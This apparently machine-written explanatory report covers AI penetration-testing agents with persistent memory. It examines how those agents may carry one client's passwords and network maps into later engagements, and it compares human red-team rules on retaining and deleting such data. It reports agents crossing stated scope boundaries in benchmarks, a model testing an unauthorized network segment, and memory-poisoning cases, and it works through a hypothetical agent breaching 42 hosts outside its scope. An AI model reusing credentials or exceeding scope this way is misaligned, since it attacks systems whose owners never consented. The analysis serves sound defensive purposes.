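# Reuse of credentials and target knowledge between engagements by AI agents with persistent memory

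## Engagements, authorization and agent memory

A penetration test is a simulated attack on a computer system, authorized by its owner to find weaknesses before real attackers do. Human specialists have long done this work, and software agents built on large language models now do some of it. If an agent's memory persists between jobs, it may still have one client's passwords and network maps when it starts work for another.

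An engagement is one authorized job against named systems, with a start, an end and a client or commander who approved it. Carryover is using credentials or target knowledge from one engagement in a later one. Target knowledge means facts about particular systems, such as host lists, network maps, weaknesses and staff names. It does not include general techniques, which are lessons that identify no particular client or system.

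With carryover, the set of systems an agent can get into may grow from job to job beyond what any one job allowed. Suppose an agent has kept one working password from each of ten clients. Its eleventh job authorizes it to test only one company's network, but it can also get into the networks of the ten earlier clients.

### Penetration tests and red-team exercises

*Hackers or Hallucinators?* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026), a comparison of AI systems for penetration testing, reports that a full test typically costs 2,500 to 50,000 dollars and that hourly billing limits about 71 percent of projects to a single week. At that pace, a human or AI tester can work on dozens of engagements in a year.

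The standard American description of the work is the *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (Scarfone, Souppaya and colleagues, 2008), published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It divides a test into four phases. In planning, the parties set rules and goals and management gives its approval, all before anyone touches the systems. In discovery, the testers collect host names, network addresses, employee names and software versions, and compare what they find with databases of known weaknesses. In the attack phase, they try to exploit those weaknesses, and each success may give them access to further systems and lead to more discovery. Reporting runs alongside the other phases and ends with a document on what the testers found and how to fix it.

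A test normally produces knowledge of the target, and often credentials too, since testers may recover passwords or find them written on paper. Scarfone and colleagues advise treating all test results as sensitive because the results identify weaknesses that an adversary could exploit.

A red-team exercise is broader. NIST's *red team exercise* entry defines it as a simulated adversarial attempt, under realistic conditions, to compromise an organization's missions or business processes. It assesses the security of the whole organization, including how well its defenders respond. NIST's control for these exercises, which myctrl.tools' *CA-8(2) Red Team Exercises* reproduces, allows for deception of staff as well as technical attacks, and requires the team to follow the applicable rules of engagement. Either kind of test may be covert, meaning that upper management has approved it but the organization's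 IT staff do not know about it.

### Scope and rules of engagement

A tester's actions on a network can look exactly like a break-in. The difference is approval, so the written record of it is very important. The scope is the part of that record that states which systems and actions the engagement authorizes.

Scarfone and colleagues recommend that the parties identify systems by network address and list any systems the testers must leave alone, such as a payroll database too important to risk. Testers should check that the public addresses in scope belong to the client, because a client can approve attacks only on what it controls. If some of the client's systems sit on another company's network, that company usually has to consent in writing too. Similar consent is usually needed for a machine that several organizations share. Scope also covers what testers may do. For example, the parties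 may permit scanning but forbid creating or altering files, and the wording should be unambiguous.

The rules of engagement are the written terms that set an engagement's scope, limits, contacts and handling of data. Under the definition in NIST's *Rules of Engagement (ROE)* entry, they give the team authority to carry out defined activities without asking for further permission. That is their practical value, since an organization's own policies normally prohibit the very attacks that a penetration test requires. The template in the 2008 guide has places for the following:

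- the names of everyone on the test team, and of the client's managers and incident responders;
- the schedule, including the permitted hours, and the locations from which the team may work;
- the equipment and tools that the team may use;
- the authorized systems and the excluded ones;
- the procedure for stopping if something breaks or a real intruder turns up, and for starting again;
- the rules for collecting, storing, sending and destroying test data;
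- the signatures of, at a minimum, the team leader and the client's senior management.

To depart from these terms, a team needs specific permission, normally in writing, from the original signatory or the person in command. In military and intelligence operations, a commander takes the client's place, and authority comes from orders and law instead of a contract.

All of this ties permission to particular people, systems and dates. The means of entry that a test turns up carry no such limits.

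### Credentials, and why most work for whoever holds them

In everyday security usage, a credential is anything that proves identity to a system. NIST's *Glossary* for digital identity defines it more narrowly, as the record that binds an identity to a password or key, and calls the password itself an "authenticator". The main kinds of credential differ in how long they last and how much access they give.

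Passwords are the most familiar kind of credential. NIST classes them as long-term secrets, which means that a thief can use a stolen password to impersonate the account holder until someone resets it by hand. Private keys, which are long secret numbers that a person or program uses in a calculation to prove its identity, also tend to stay valid for a long time.

A token is a piece of data that a sign-in service issues after checking who someone is, so that the person doesn't have to log in again for every application. The NIST draft *Protecting Tokens and Assertions from Forgery, Theft, and Misuse* (Galluzzo and Regenscheid, 2025) distinguishes three types. An identity token contains facts about the user. An access token gives access to a specific resource, often to a program running with no human present. A refresh token is used to get new tokens when the old ones expire, so whoever has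 one can extend a session well beyond the life of any single access token. A session cookie does a similar job in a web browser, which sends it with each request so that the site recognizes a user who has already logged in.

Signing keys are rarer and more powerful. The sign-in service uses one to sign the tokens it issues, so a thief can use it to forge tokens that other systems accept. In one case that Galluzzo and Regenscheid recount, foreign intruders used a stolen signing key that should have worked only in a vendor's commercial environment. Because of failures in token checking, the key also gave them access to government mailboxes, and they took more than 60,000 emails from a single agency. A credential can thus work on more systems than its issuer intended, which is a separate issue from what a tester has permission to do.

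Most of these items work for anyone who has a copy. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Jones and Hardt, 2012), the internet standard for one common type, defines a bearer token as one that "any party in possession of the token" can use in any way that any other holder can. The server checks that the token is valid, but it does not check how the sender obtained it and cannot detect whether the engagement it came from has ended.

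The FIDO Alliance, an industry body for sign-in standards, describes one exception: access tokens that work only if the sender also proves possession of a matching cryptographic key. Galluzzo and Regenscheid describe another, an emerging technique that ties a browser session to a key inside one device. Both make a copied token much less useful to a thief. They do less to prevent carryover between engagements, because an agent that keeps running on the same machine may still have both the key and the token.

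### Models, agents and sessions

A large language model takes in text and produces text. Its output depends on its weights, which are numbers set in training, and on the text in its context window, which can hold only a limited amount at once. An agent is a model inside a program that lets it act. The program gives the model a task and a set of tools, such as a command line, a web browser or a network scanner. The model outputs a request to use a tool, the program runs the tool and adds the result to the context, and the model selects the next step. This repeats until the task is done or the program stops it.

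Little of this machinery is specific to hacking. When Peng and colleagues ran 13 open-source penetration-testing systems and two general coding agents on the same challenges, the coding agents scored 72 and 69 with only minimal instructions, ahead of most of the purpose-built systems. They also found that memory management was a key factor in performance. That finding mostly concerns memory within a task, but it explains why developers of such agents work on memory. A long test produces more text than the context window can hold, and an agent that loses track of an early discovery may fail later.

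A session is one bounded run of an agent. In the simplest design, the agent loses everything it has learned when the session ends. In *Always-On Agents*, a survey of 435 works, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) call such agents episodic and point out that this makes safety much simpler. An episodic agent is behaving well if its current instructions are clean and its current tool calls are authorized. An "always-on" agent is one whose behavior depends on information it accumulated earlier, even if it doesn't run all the time, so checking only its current instructions and tool calls is not enough.

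### How a memory gets from one job into the next

Persistent memory is stored information that outlives a task and can enter the agent's context in a later one. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *What If Prompt Injection Never Left?*, separate the two halves of that definition. They write *P* for everything that survives a session and *p* for the portion that the system loads at a given step. The context that the model sees is then

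*C* = *A*(*I*, *H*, *p*, *q*)

where *I* stands for the developer's standing instructions, *H* for the history of the current session, *q* for the current input, and *A* for the procedure that assembles them. *P* sets the limit on what could come back. Only *p* affects what the model does now.

An invented case shows the steps. In March an agent tests a retailer and finds an administrator's password for a backup server.

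1. Writing. During the job or at its end, the agent or the program around it decides what to keep. The entry might be the full record of commands and results, or a note that the model writes: the server's name, the password, the date, and the fact that the retailer's rules of engagement run until March 31.

2. Summarizing and indexing. To save space, the system may condense many entries into a few. It also organizes them for searching, for example by turning each into a list of numbers such that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. Condensing loses detail. Ding and colleagues warn that it can drop the exact identifier or date that a later action needs, while the summary still does well on general tests of recall. In the retailer's case the password might survive and the end date vanish.

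3. Retrieval. In May the agent starts work for a hospital that uses the same backup software. Some systems load certain memories by default at the start of every session. Others search the store when the current task seems to call for it, and the March entry matches because the software is the same. Similarity of subject is a poor guide to whether an entry belongs in the present job. Peng and colleagues saw a related problem with reference libraries that developers attach to attack agents: in three of six systems, scores rose markedly when the researchers removed the library, chiefly because the retrieved material did not fit the target and sent the agent down wrong paths.

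4. Entry into the context. The program places the retrieved text in the context window beside the hospital's instructions. To the model both are text. Unless the entry states where the password came from and under whose authority, the model has little basis for telling a fact about the hospital from a leftover of the retailer's test.

The agent then acts and may write a new entry that builds on the old one. A full cycle would also include checking entries before storage, correcting or deleting them, and undoing their effects. Ding and colleagues found that research concentrates on accumulating and retrieving information, with less work on governing it or giving it up.

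### Where information can outlive a task

The memory store is one of five places where information from an engagement can persist. These places differ in who can see the information and who can delete it.

A designed memory store is a database or set of notes that developers build to serve as the agent's memory. The agent reads it and usually writes to it. The operator, the firm or unit that runs the agent, can inspect and delete entries, but a client ordinarily cannot see them. Deletion may be incomplete, because a summary made from an entry can remain after the entry is deleted.

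Files and logs accumulate even if nobody has designed a memory for the agent. Scarfone and colleagues recommend that test machines automatically record the testers' actions, and an agent also leaves scripts, saved outputs and draft reports in its working folders. The operator's administrators can read and delete these, and so can the agent if its tools can access the folders. The client controls any files left on its own machines, if it knows about them. Ordinary deletion is not always enough, because recovery software can restore a file that has not been overwritten.

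Services shared between runs include databases, code repositories, message queues and workspaces. A later run may find whatever an earlier run left there, even if the agent has no memory feature and every session starts with an empty context. The service's administrator controls deletion and may be neither the agent's operator nor the client. The operator and the client may not know that the service holds anything from the test.

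Saved approvals and live tokens preserve permission and access, respectively. An approval might be a setting that lets the agent use a certain tool without asking again. The operator can usually view and withdraw it, but an outdated approval can leave the agent with a wrong record of what it may do. Deleting the agent's copy of a token doesn't stop the token from working for any other holder. It works until it expires or its issuer revokes it, and in an engagement the issuer is typically the client or a company that runs the client's sign-in service. Galluzzo and Regenscheid note that revocation is straightforward where a central server tracks each session, but limited where the token itself carries everything an application needs to decide whether to grant access.

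Model weights are the hardest to inspect. They change only if somebody trains the model further, for instance on transcripts of earlier engagements to make it a better tester. Nobody can then look up or delete a client's password in the weights as they could in a file, and the developer can only check for it by questioning the model. Whoever controls the training can remove it by going back to an earlier version of the model or by training again without the transcripts, but the client can do neither. The client can change a password, but a network map or a list of weaknesses stays accurate until somebody rebuilds or repairs the systems.

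## When reuse of earlier access or knowledge exceeds authorization

Reuse begins when an agent acts on something it kept from an earlier engagement, for example by logging in with an old password or picking targets from an old network map. Keeping the password or map is not reuse, though it may breach the earlier contract's rules on data.

Unauthorized carryover is carryover that neither the earlier nor the current authorization permits. The act needs two permissions, which different people may control. Permission to act on a system, such as a server that the agent logs in to, has to come from whoever controls the system. Permission to use the item normally has to come from the client in whose engagement the agent obtained it. The two permissions can come from different authorizations. For example, if client A lets the testers use its passwords in other work, and client B lets them attack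 its servers, an agent that tries A's passwords on B's servers stays within its authority. If either permission is missing, the carryover is unauthorized. In a military operation, one commander may be able to give both permissions.

The definition applies regardless of knowledge or intent. An agent may retrieve an old, unlabeled password, mistake it for one of the current client's, and carry it over. The operator may deserve less blame for that, but the earlier client still gave no permission.

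### Data isolation

Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, give a formal account that covers much of this. They treat security as a relation between an action and its context. Deleting a file, for instance, may be routine cleanup or sabotage, depending on who asked for it and why. In slightly simplified notation, the execution context at step *t* is

*C*ₜ = (*p*, *Tr*ₜ₋₁, *M*ₜ, *E*ₜ, *S*ₜ, *G*)

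Here *p* is the user's request (in the previous section's formula it stood for the loaded part of memory). *Tr* is the record of actions and results so far, *M* is the persistent memory, *E* is the state of outside systems, and *S* is the set of users and system processes that have proved their identity. *G* is a permission graph whose core is a list *R* of permitted pairs of sources. A "source" is anything that produces information, such as a user, a file, a database or the agent itself. If (*s*, *s′*) is in *R*, source *s* is permitted to access or influence *s′*.

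An action is secure only if it passes four tests. The task as a whole must still serve an authorized objective, and the individual action must serve it too. Instructions must come from an authenticated source, or at least lead to an action that serves the objective. Finally, information must flow only where *R* permits, which Siu and colleagues call data isolation. Checking data isolation takes four steps:

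1. Take the argument *x* that the agent is about to send in a tool call, such as a password.
2. Trace *x* back to every source *s* that it came from.
3. List every destination *s′* that will receive it.
4. Look up each pair. If even one pair (*s*, *s′*) is not in *R*, the action violates data isolation.

In the main example, an agent sees an administrator's credential on day 1 while debugging a database in a development environment, where programmers try things out. On day 5 it reuses the credential for an unrelated access check in the production environment, which serves real users. Neither day's work looks wrong by itself. The violation is carrying the credential from one session to the other, so a benchmark that clears the agent's memory between tasks cannot detect it. In a similar example, an agent reviews test code that contains a key and later puts the same key into production software.

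The framework needs some adjustment for penetration testing. Siu and colleagues index the memory and the set of authenticated sources by time, but not the permission graph. Suppose somebody adds the pair (A's engagement, A's servers) to *R* when A approves its test, and nobody removes it afterwards. An agent that returns to A's servers while testing B then passes the data isolation check. It might also pass the check that its action serves the current objective, if A's network offers a way into B's. To catch this case, whoever maintains *R* has to delete an engagement's pairs on the day it ends.

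Target knowledge is harder to trace than a credential. The formula applies to what the agent sends, but a remembered network map may affect only which server the agent tries first, and B could have supplied that server's address. In their prose, Siu and colleagues describe leakage more broadly, to include data from one context that "influences actions" in another. This covers the map, but they acknowledge that tracing information through a neural network is an unsolved problem. They also designed the framework for one agent acting for one user, and say that it does not fully address agents that serve several parties with different permissions.

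Contextual integrity, an older theory of privacy, includes the terms on which information is passed, which a pair in *R* leaves out. As *Privacy Conductor* (2026) summarizes it, the theory describes each flow of information by its subject, sender, recipient, type and these terms, called the "transmission principle". A flow is appropriate only if all five fit the norms of the context. For a password that a tester finds at A, the terms might be "for this test only", which would rule out later use even on A's own servers.

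### Two clients and one supplier

In this invented example, clients A and B use the same supplier, whose technicians log in to customers' computers to maintain them. An agent tests A. Afterwards, its memory contains A's passwords, a map of A's network and a password that the supplier's technicians use there. The agent then tests B, whose scope is 25 networked computers. The operator runs B's test once with the agent's earlier memory and again with that memory removed, as a fresh-memory control.

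| Hosts the agent gets into | Fresh memory | With memory of A |
|---|---|---|
| B's hosts (25 in scope) | 15 | 21 |
| The supplier's hosts | 0 | 12 |
| A's hosts | 0 | 30 |
| Total outside B's scope | 0 | 42 |

With its memory, the agent gets into 63 hosts, two thirds of which are outside B's scope. A authorized attacks on its own 30 hosts, but that authorization ended with A's engagement, and B cannot renew it. Nobody authorized attacks on the supplier's 12 hosts, and being the supplier's customers does not entitle A or B to approve them.

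The six extra hosts at B are harder to classify. They are in scope and B wants them attacked, so a reviewer who checks the agent's list of hosts against B's scope will find nothing wrong. However, the agent got into them with the technicians' password, which it learned at A. B's permission covers the hosts but not another client's secrets, and A allowed the password to be used only in its own test. The six hosts are therefore unauthorized carryover too, unless A agreed to the reuse. The supplier would probably have to agree as well, since the password belongs to its staff. In Siu and colleagues' terms, the pair from A's engagement to B's hosts is missing from *R*. It still makes sense to count these six separately from the 42, because their owner had approved the attack.

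The extra hosts also change what B learns from the test. The agent gets into 60 percent of B's hosts with fresh memory and 84 percent with memory of A. The lower figure better estimates how far an intruder who starts with nothing would get, and the higher one is better for an intruder who has already broken into A. B might want both, but a report with only the higher figure would mislead it. The operator also cannot explain the gap without revealing something about security at A and the supplier, so it would do better to approach them first. With their agreement, it could warn B about the shared password, or B could order a test in which the supplier provides the password for that purpose.

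### Scope creep, memory poisoning and general technique

Scope creep happens when an agent exceeds the limits of its current job, and it requires no memory of any other job. *ScopeBench* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026) measured it with 30 security tasks in which the agent could reach its goal only by crossing a stated boundary. Across eight models, agents crossed it in an estimated 13 to 66 percent of runs. Those rates are an upper bound for jobs in which a permitted route to the goal also exists. None of these violations was carryover, including those in tasks about reusing a credential found during the same job, because each task ran in its own isolated environment with no earlier engagement.

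*Beyond Automation* (2026), a study of human testers who work with language models, records similar behavior. In one case, a participant asked the model to test connectivity to two authorized parts of a network. The model discovered a third part and tested it too, without being told to.

Carryover and scope creep can occur together, as at the supplier's 12 hosts, but they need different controls. A filter that blocks every address outside B's scope would prevent all 42 out-of-scope intrusions in the example, but it would not protect the six hosts inside the scope. In *ScopeBench*, Caldwell and colleagues count a forbidden call as a violation even if the target returns an error. That rule suits both problems, because trying A's password on a server is a use of it whether or not the login works.

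In memory poisoning, as Siu and colleagues define it, an attacker plants misleading or malicious information in an agent's memory, which later causes a wrong decision about what the agent may do. In their example, a malicious document leads an agent to store a note that a user named Alice has temporary administrator rights over all databases, and the agent later gives Alice access. Carryover requires neither an attacker nor false information. The password from A is genuine and the agent obtained it legitimately, so a filter that looks for false or hostile entries would probably let it through.

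An agent may keep general techniques, such as "check whether backup servers still have their factory password". American trade secret law makes a similar distinction for employees. According to *The General Knowledge, Skill, and Experience Paradox* (2019), courts in all fifty states hold that an employer cannot protect an employee's general knowledge, skill and experience as a trade secret. The paradox is that employers may share real secrets with staff, but those secrets lose protection if they become part of that general knowledge. Similarly, a fact about one client in an agent's notes can turn into a general "lesson" after a few rounds of summarizing.

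*The Chinese Wall Security Policy* (Brewer and Nash, 1989) formalizes, for computer security, the practice by which financial firms keep one client's secrets from analysts who advise its competitors. The policy groups files by company, and companies by line of business. A user may open any company's files except those of a competitor of a company whose files the user has already opened. A further rule restricts writing so that sensitive information never leaves its own company's files, while "sanitized" information may circulate freely. Sanitized information is disguised so that nobody can discover which company it came from, and Brewer and Nash note that this works only with enough data to prevent readers from working backwards.

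If A and B are not competitors, this policy would let the same agent work for both, but the rule on writing would still keep A's password out of B's test. The point about having enough data also helps decide what an agent can keep. A pattern it has seen at forty clients is probably safe to keep as technique, but if it has seen the pattern once, at the only hospital it ever tested, the "general" lesson may only describe that hospital. An agent can't avoid these restrictions by starting a new session with its old memory. Brewer and Nash apply their rules to the user and not to each program the user runs for much the same reason, because otherwise anyone could get past the wall by switching programs.

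### Hard cases

Suppose A hires the same operator again a year later, and the agent still has last year's passwords. A can permit their reuse because it controls both the systems and the secrets. Brewer and Nash's rule also always lets an analyst return to the files of the same company. But the new engagement needs its own permission, because A may have sold some of the servers since then. A may also want to know what an outsider without earlier access could do, and using the old passwords would spoil that test.

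The agent may have changed too. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (2026) uses the term "authorization continuity" for a rule that determines when an old grant still applies after a change in an agent's memory, tools or task. An agent that has tested thirty other companies since it last tested A is not quite the one that A approved. If A's new terms cover last year's servers and allow the testers to use last year's findings, the carryover is authorized. If the terms don't mention the findings, the operator should ask A.

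A guessed password can draw on general technique or on target knowledge. If the agent noticed at A that staff build passwords from the company's name and the year, and it tries the same pattern at B, it is using general technique, because many organizations have this habit and any tester might try it. But if the shared supplier has its own formula for setting passwords at each customer, and the agent worked out the formula from what it saw at A, then its guess at B uses target knowledge about the supplier, even though it has never seen the password. A fresh-memory control helps to separate the two cases. If the agent makes the same guess without its memory of A, the guess did not depend on A.

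Some credentials are already public, for example because criminals have published a stolen database. They are no longer secret, but a tester still needs permission to enter the system. A published password to one of A's servers gives a tester no more right to enter that server during B's engagement than a secret one would. Whether a tester may use a public credential on B's own servers depends on B's terms, and customs vary. Leon and Ayrey, writing for the company Truffle Security, report that bug bounty programs, in which companies pay outsiders for reporting weaknesses, typically but not always forbid researchers from checking whether keys from data breaches work, partly because rewards would create a market for stolen credentials. Intigriti, a platform that runs such programs, distinguishes leaks by where they appear, and may treat one on an outside site as in scope if the researcher found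 it by ordinary web browsing. If B's terms allow the use of such a credential, an agent that remembers it from A's test can avoid relying on that test as its source by finding the credential again in public during B's engagement and recording where it found it.

Knowledge of a flaw in widely used software usually counts as general technique, even if the agent first encountered the flaw at A, because it is a fact about the product. Knowledge that A has not yet fixed the flaw is target knowledge, and so is a list of B's servers that run the software, copied from the supplier's records during A's test. The distinction is less clear if the supplier wrote the software only for A and B, because knowledge of the flaw then points to particular systems. It is also less clear if the agent discovered a flaw that nobody has published, because A's contract may treat the discovery as a confidential finding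 until the maker has fixed the flaw.

### The argument in steps

The claim that memory can take an agent beyond its authority rests on three premises.

1. Authority belongs to a job and ends with it. Manson, in *The Scope of Consent*, observes that people who consent keep their rights and make only a limited exception, for certain people to do certain things. Someone who lends a camera for five days has not lent it for a week, and has not lent the car at all. Dougherty (2021), in a book also called *The Scope of Consent*, concludes that certain evidence about how to interpret a person's consent determines what it covers. For a penetration test, the best evidence is the rules of engagement. *From Capability to Assurance in Autonomous Penetration-Testing Harnesses* (2026) puts the principle briefly: "The engagement boundary belongs to the client." Operators already write this into an agent's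 instructions. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025) reproduces a prompt that gives an agent a username and password for a university's computer science networks and tells it to use them only within the listed addresses. The premise is weakest where a client has set no end date, and statutes may then have to settle when the authority ended.

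2. Holding a secret confers no right to use it. A server accepts a bearer token from anyone who has a copy, which is a fact about the server and not about permission. Someone might object that a token is itself a permission, since Jones and Hardt describe an access token as representing an authorization. But the issuer gave that authorization to a particular program, with a particular scope and duration. A copy in a tester's notes still represents somebody else's authorization. The tester may use it during the engagement only because the rules of engagement allow that.

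3. Memory keeps the ability after the right has gone. *Lingering Authority* (2026) names a small-scale version of this in coding agents, where access granted for one part of a task stays usable after that part is finished. In its example, the system gives an agent temporary access to one extra file and then takes it away. That works because the same system grants and revokes the access. The operator of a penetration-testing agent has no such control over a client's passwords. Ding and colleagues found almost no research on retiring a token when the authority behind it lapses. The premise does depend on the client's response, since it no longer holds for a password that A has changed.

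An agent can therefore reach hosts that no one has ever authorized it to access. In the example, B's current grant covers 25 hosts and A's expired grant covered the 30 at A, but no grant ever covered the supplier's 12. This shows what can happen, but experiments are needed to determine whether a given agent actually retrieves an old password and uses it.

### Objections

Human testers also remember their earlier clients, and some contracts allow for this. Morgan Lewis' *Residuals Clauses vs. Feedback Licenses* (2025), a law firm's note on contracts, describes clauses that let a company use whatever its staff retain in "unaided memory", even if the information was originally confidential. These clauses exist because people often cannot separate what they learned on a project from what they know in general. But they typically exclude written or recorded material, and an agent's memory store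 is a written record that an operator can search, sort and delete.

Even for people, having memorized something is not always a defense. In *Al Minor & Assoc., Inc. v. Martin*, a 2008 case about a firm that managed retirement plans, the Ohio Supreme Court held that client information kept its trade secret protection even though a former employee had memorized it. The objection has more force for an agent whose developer has trained it further on transcripts of past engagements, because technique and secrets are hard to separate in a model's weights, as they are in human memory. That seems a good reason to keep client secrets out of the training data.

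The need for a realistic test does not justify reusing the password, even though real attackers would reuse it. The Bank of England's *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments*, a guide to security tests of financial firms, does promote tests that mimic what attackers do. Intruders do move between companies through shared suppliers, and B has good reason to want to know about that risk. But a test imitates an attacker within limits that the system's owner has accepted, and the same guide treats collaboration among all stakeholders as central to its method. A has not agreed to be the starting point for an attack on B. Reusing the password would also be partly unrealistic, because the agent learned it in a test that A had approved, and most of B's real attackers will not have had that help. B can get a realistic test by ordering one that starts from a compromised supplier, with the supplier's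 consent.

Clients may also consent to carryover, which makes it authorized, and an operator could offer a lower price or a better-informed test in return. However, Manson notes that the power to consent typically covers only obligations owed to the person consenting. A can therefore allow reuse of its own passwords and B can allow access to its own servers, but neither can consent for the supplier.

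The wording of the consent also matters. Manson discusses people who donate blood or tissue samples for future medical research. They can agree to studies that nobody has yet planned, but that does not permit the sale of their data or its use by the police. By the same reasoning, a clause that lets an agent "learn from this engagement" would cover general technique, but hardly trying the client's passwords at other companies, which few clients would expect. Manson suggests that anyone who wants to depart from shared expectations should say so, which in this case would be the operator. CREST, which accredits security testing firms, similarly holds that its members should inform clients of AI use that may affect data handling. For a client's consent to carryover to be meaningful, the operator would have to say which items the agent will keep, for how long, and on whose systems it may use them.

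## What human red teams do with credentials and findings after an engagement

Human testers also finish an engagement with the client's passwords and network maps. Most of their profession's rules for what happens next cover things that someone can inspect or wipe, such as laptops, reports and accounts on the client's machines. Nobody can wipe a tester's memory, so contracts restrict how testers may use what they remember.

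The rules differ in how binding they are. The 2008 guide by Scarfone and colleagues is voluntary for companies. The Penetration Testing Execution Standard's *Post Exploitation*, an undated community text, lists terms for testers to agree on with each client.

Banks face stricter rules under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which obliges large banks and some other financial firms to have testers attack their live systems. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025), now in force, sets the terms of those tests. It follows TIBER-EU, the European Central Bank's (ECB's) framework for red-team tests based on intelligence about real attackers. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Guide* (2025) covers how the most significant banks should use the framework to meet DORA's requirements. The main source for contract terms is the ECB's *TIBER-EU Guidance for Service Provider Procurement*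 (2025), which advises banks on hiring testers.

Companies with their own red teams write their own rules. For example, the software company GitLab publishes its *Red Team Rules of Engagement*, last changed in February 2025. The rules govern a team that tests only GitLab.

### Storage and separation between clients

Scarfone and colleagues make the testers responsible for storing what they collect. They recommend encrypting it and keeping it on removable media or on a system isolated from the everyday network, with a separate login for the encrypted part. They also suggest reserving some laptops only for testing and perhaps disconnecting them between tests. In hotel rooms, they recommend securing laptops with a cable lock.

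Under the Penetration Testing Execution Standard, testers must encrypt everything they gather. If a law regulates the data, they may not copy it onto their own systems and must show the client only proof of access, such as file names or a count of records. They need the client's consent before using outside services to crack passwords or sharing any other data with third parties. An agent whose model runs on another company's servers would presumably need that consent for nearly everything it does, because the contents of its context window go to that company.

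Encryption keeps outsiders away from the data, but a tester who can unlock a drive holding ten clients' passwords can read them all. In Red Teams' *Keeping Engagement Data Secure*, a practitioner describes a simple way to keep clients' data separate. Each engagement gets its own external drive, its own thumb drive and a laptop that the tester has wiped and reinstalled. The tester stores everything collected from the client, encrypted, on the external drive by the end of the day. After presenting the report, the tester asks whether the client wants the data returned, stored or destroyed, then wipes the laptop again and installs a new operating system.

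This routine removes every file from the laptop, so the tester never has to decide which ones are sensitive. Keeping the data in one place also makes it easy to return or destroy. The practitioner admits to occasional exceptions with thumb drives, and it is unclear how many other testers work this way.

The same practitioner gives each client a code name so that colleagues can discuss a job within earshot of another client. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025) requires code names. The ECB's procurement guidance also recommends using a code name while a bank is still choosing a provider, because the security community is small and a provider's staff may know someone who defends the bank.

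### What the client's report contains

The Penetration Testing Execution Standard bars passwords from the final report, even in encrypted form, unless the testers mask them so well that no reader could reconstruct or guess them. Testers must treat screenshots and tables containing sensitive data the same way. To keep the people involved anonymous, GitLab's rules leave the names of compromised accounts and laptops out of its reports, which still include detailed logs of the attack. Each affected employee receives the full details privately. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Red Team Test Report Guidance* (2025) also requires the report to omit the bank's name and the testers to keep a register of every copy and who received it.

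When passwords are masked, the client still needs to know which ones to change. A European Commission regulation therefore requires testers to tell the bank, through a secure channel, which accounts they compromised. Once the bank has changed those passwords, old copies no longer work, including any on a forgotten backup or in somebody's memory. This makes notification more reliable than deletion, which removes only the copies the testers know about. But the regulation does not expressly require the bank to change the passwords, and notification does much less to prevent the reuse of target knowledge.

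### Retention, destruction and proof

Organizations and testers have good reasons to keep some records. Scarfone and colleagues note that an organization can use old results to track whether its security is improving, and that testers can use recordings of a test to answer accusations that they broke something. A payment-card industry text, which the North Carolina Office of the State Controller has posted, recommends that companies keep test results so that they can follow up on problems and show the results to their assessors. The PCI Security Standards Council's later *Penetration Testing Guidance* (2017) supplements the card industry's security standard without replacing any of its requirements.

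Those reasons apply to results and logs and hardly ever to working passwords. The client can also keep the results itself. Under the ECB's report guidance, for example, it is the bank's responsibility to retain the report. The rules on what testers must delete vary more:

| Source | What testers delete, and when | Proof for the client |
|---|---|---|
| Scarfone and colleagues | Data that nobody needs any longer; the rules of engagement may set the period | If the client bars outside testers from the data after the final report, its own expert should check the deletion |
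| Penetration Testing Execution Standard | All data gathered, once the client accepts the final report | The testers show the method and proof of destruction |
| European Commission | Captured passwords, keys and related information, at the end of testing; secure disposal of other data | No specific document |
| ECB | All sensitive information, under a procedure agreed with the bank | The suggested contract gives the bank a right to audit |
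| GitLab | Data from an employee's laptop, if the employee withdraws consent after the team has got into it; no general rule on the public page | None on the public page |

Scarfone and colleagues also distinguish degrees of deletion. "Clearing" a disk, for instance by overwriting it, prevents ordinary software from recovering the data. "Purging" it also prevents recovery by a laboratory with special equipment. The surest method is to destroy the disk, for example by shredding or melting it. Clients require different methods, so outside testers have to ask which one to use.

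In exceptional circumstances, the EU regulation lets a bank hire testers who lack the required experience, references or insurance, as long as the bank takes measures against the added risk. It allows no exception to the requirement that testers delete passwords. The bank must keep documents showing that its testers were qualified, but the regulation doesn't require it to keep documents showing that they deleted anything. The timing of deletion is also loose, because testers and defenders have up to ten weeks after the active phase to replay the attack together, and the testers probably need their logs until then, even if they have already deleted the passwords.

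GitLab's page allows its red team to use credentials it finds on company-managed systems to log in as any employee. The page does not limit this to the operation in which the team found the credentials, although each operation may have additional rules. Reusing credentials in a later operation resembles a repeat job for the same client, and GitLab could explicitly cover it in the approvals it requires for every covert operation.

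### Returning systems to their earlier state

Testers often leave things behind on the client's machines, including ways to get back in. The Penetration Testing Execution Standard requires them to remove every program, script and temporary file they placed there, along with any backdoors (hidden means of access) and user accounts they created. They must also restore the settings they changed. The client gets a list of all the changes, which clearly marks those the testers could not reverse. The ECB similarly requires testers to list anything that might remain on a bank's systems, partly because a leftover tool could confuse a later investigation.

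The EU regulation also requires testers to have "scope and date kill switches", presumably mechanisms that disable their tools outside the agreed systems or after the agreed date. Testers also need a procedure for backups, because a bank that restores an old backup may restore the test's malware with it. Similarly, if an operator deletes a client's password from an agent's memory and later restores the memory from a backup made before the deletion, the password comes back too.

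### What the tester remembers

After all this, the tester still knows a good deal about the client, so the rules restrict how that knowledge can be used. In its procurement guidance, the ECB advises that a provider should not use information from a TIBER-EU test in services for anyone else. Under the ECB's model contract terms, everyone who works on the test, including subcontractors' staff, should sign a confidentiality agreement, and the duty of confidentiality continues after the contract ends. A tester who remembers one bank's password and tries it at another therefore breaks the agreement, even if every drive from the first job has been wiped. The provider also screens its staff for past crimes relevant to the job and carries insurance that covers misconduct.

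The ECB discusses testers' knowledge more directly when a bank uses its own employees as testers. These employees know what the bank's defenders can detect, which the ECB calls "complicated to handle". It recommends adding at least an experienced outside manager. For outside testers, it highly recommends hiring a different provider for every test, for a fresh outlook. In both cases, the concern is that familiarity with a bank will spoil the next test of that bank. The confidentiality terms deal with familiarity that helps a tester get into a different bank.

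### Why this worked for people, and where it fails for agents

The standards do not explain why testers may keep what they remember, though an obvious reason is that nobody can erase it. Several features of human work have kept the risk small, and some apply to agents more than others.

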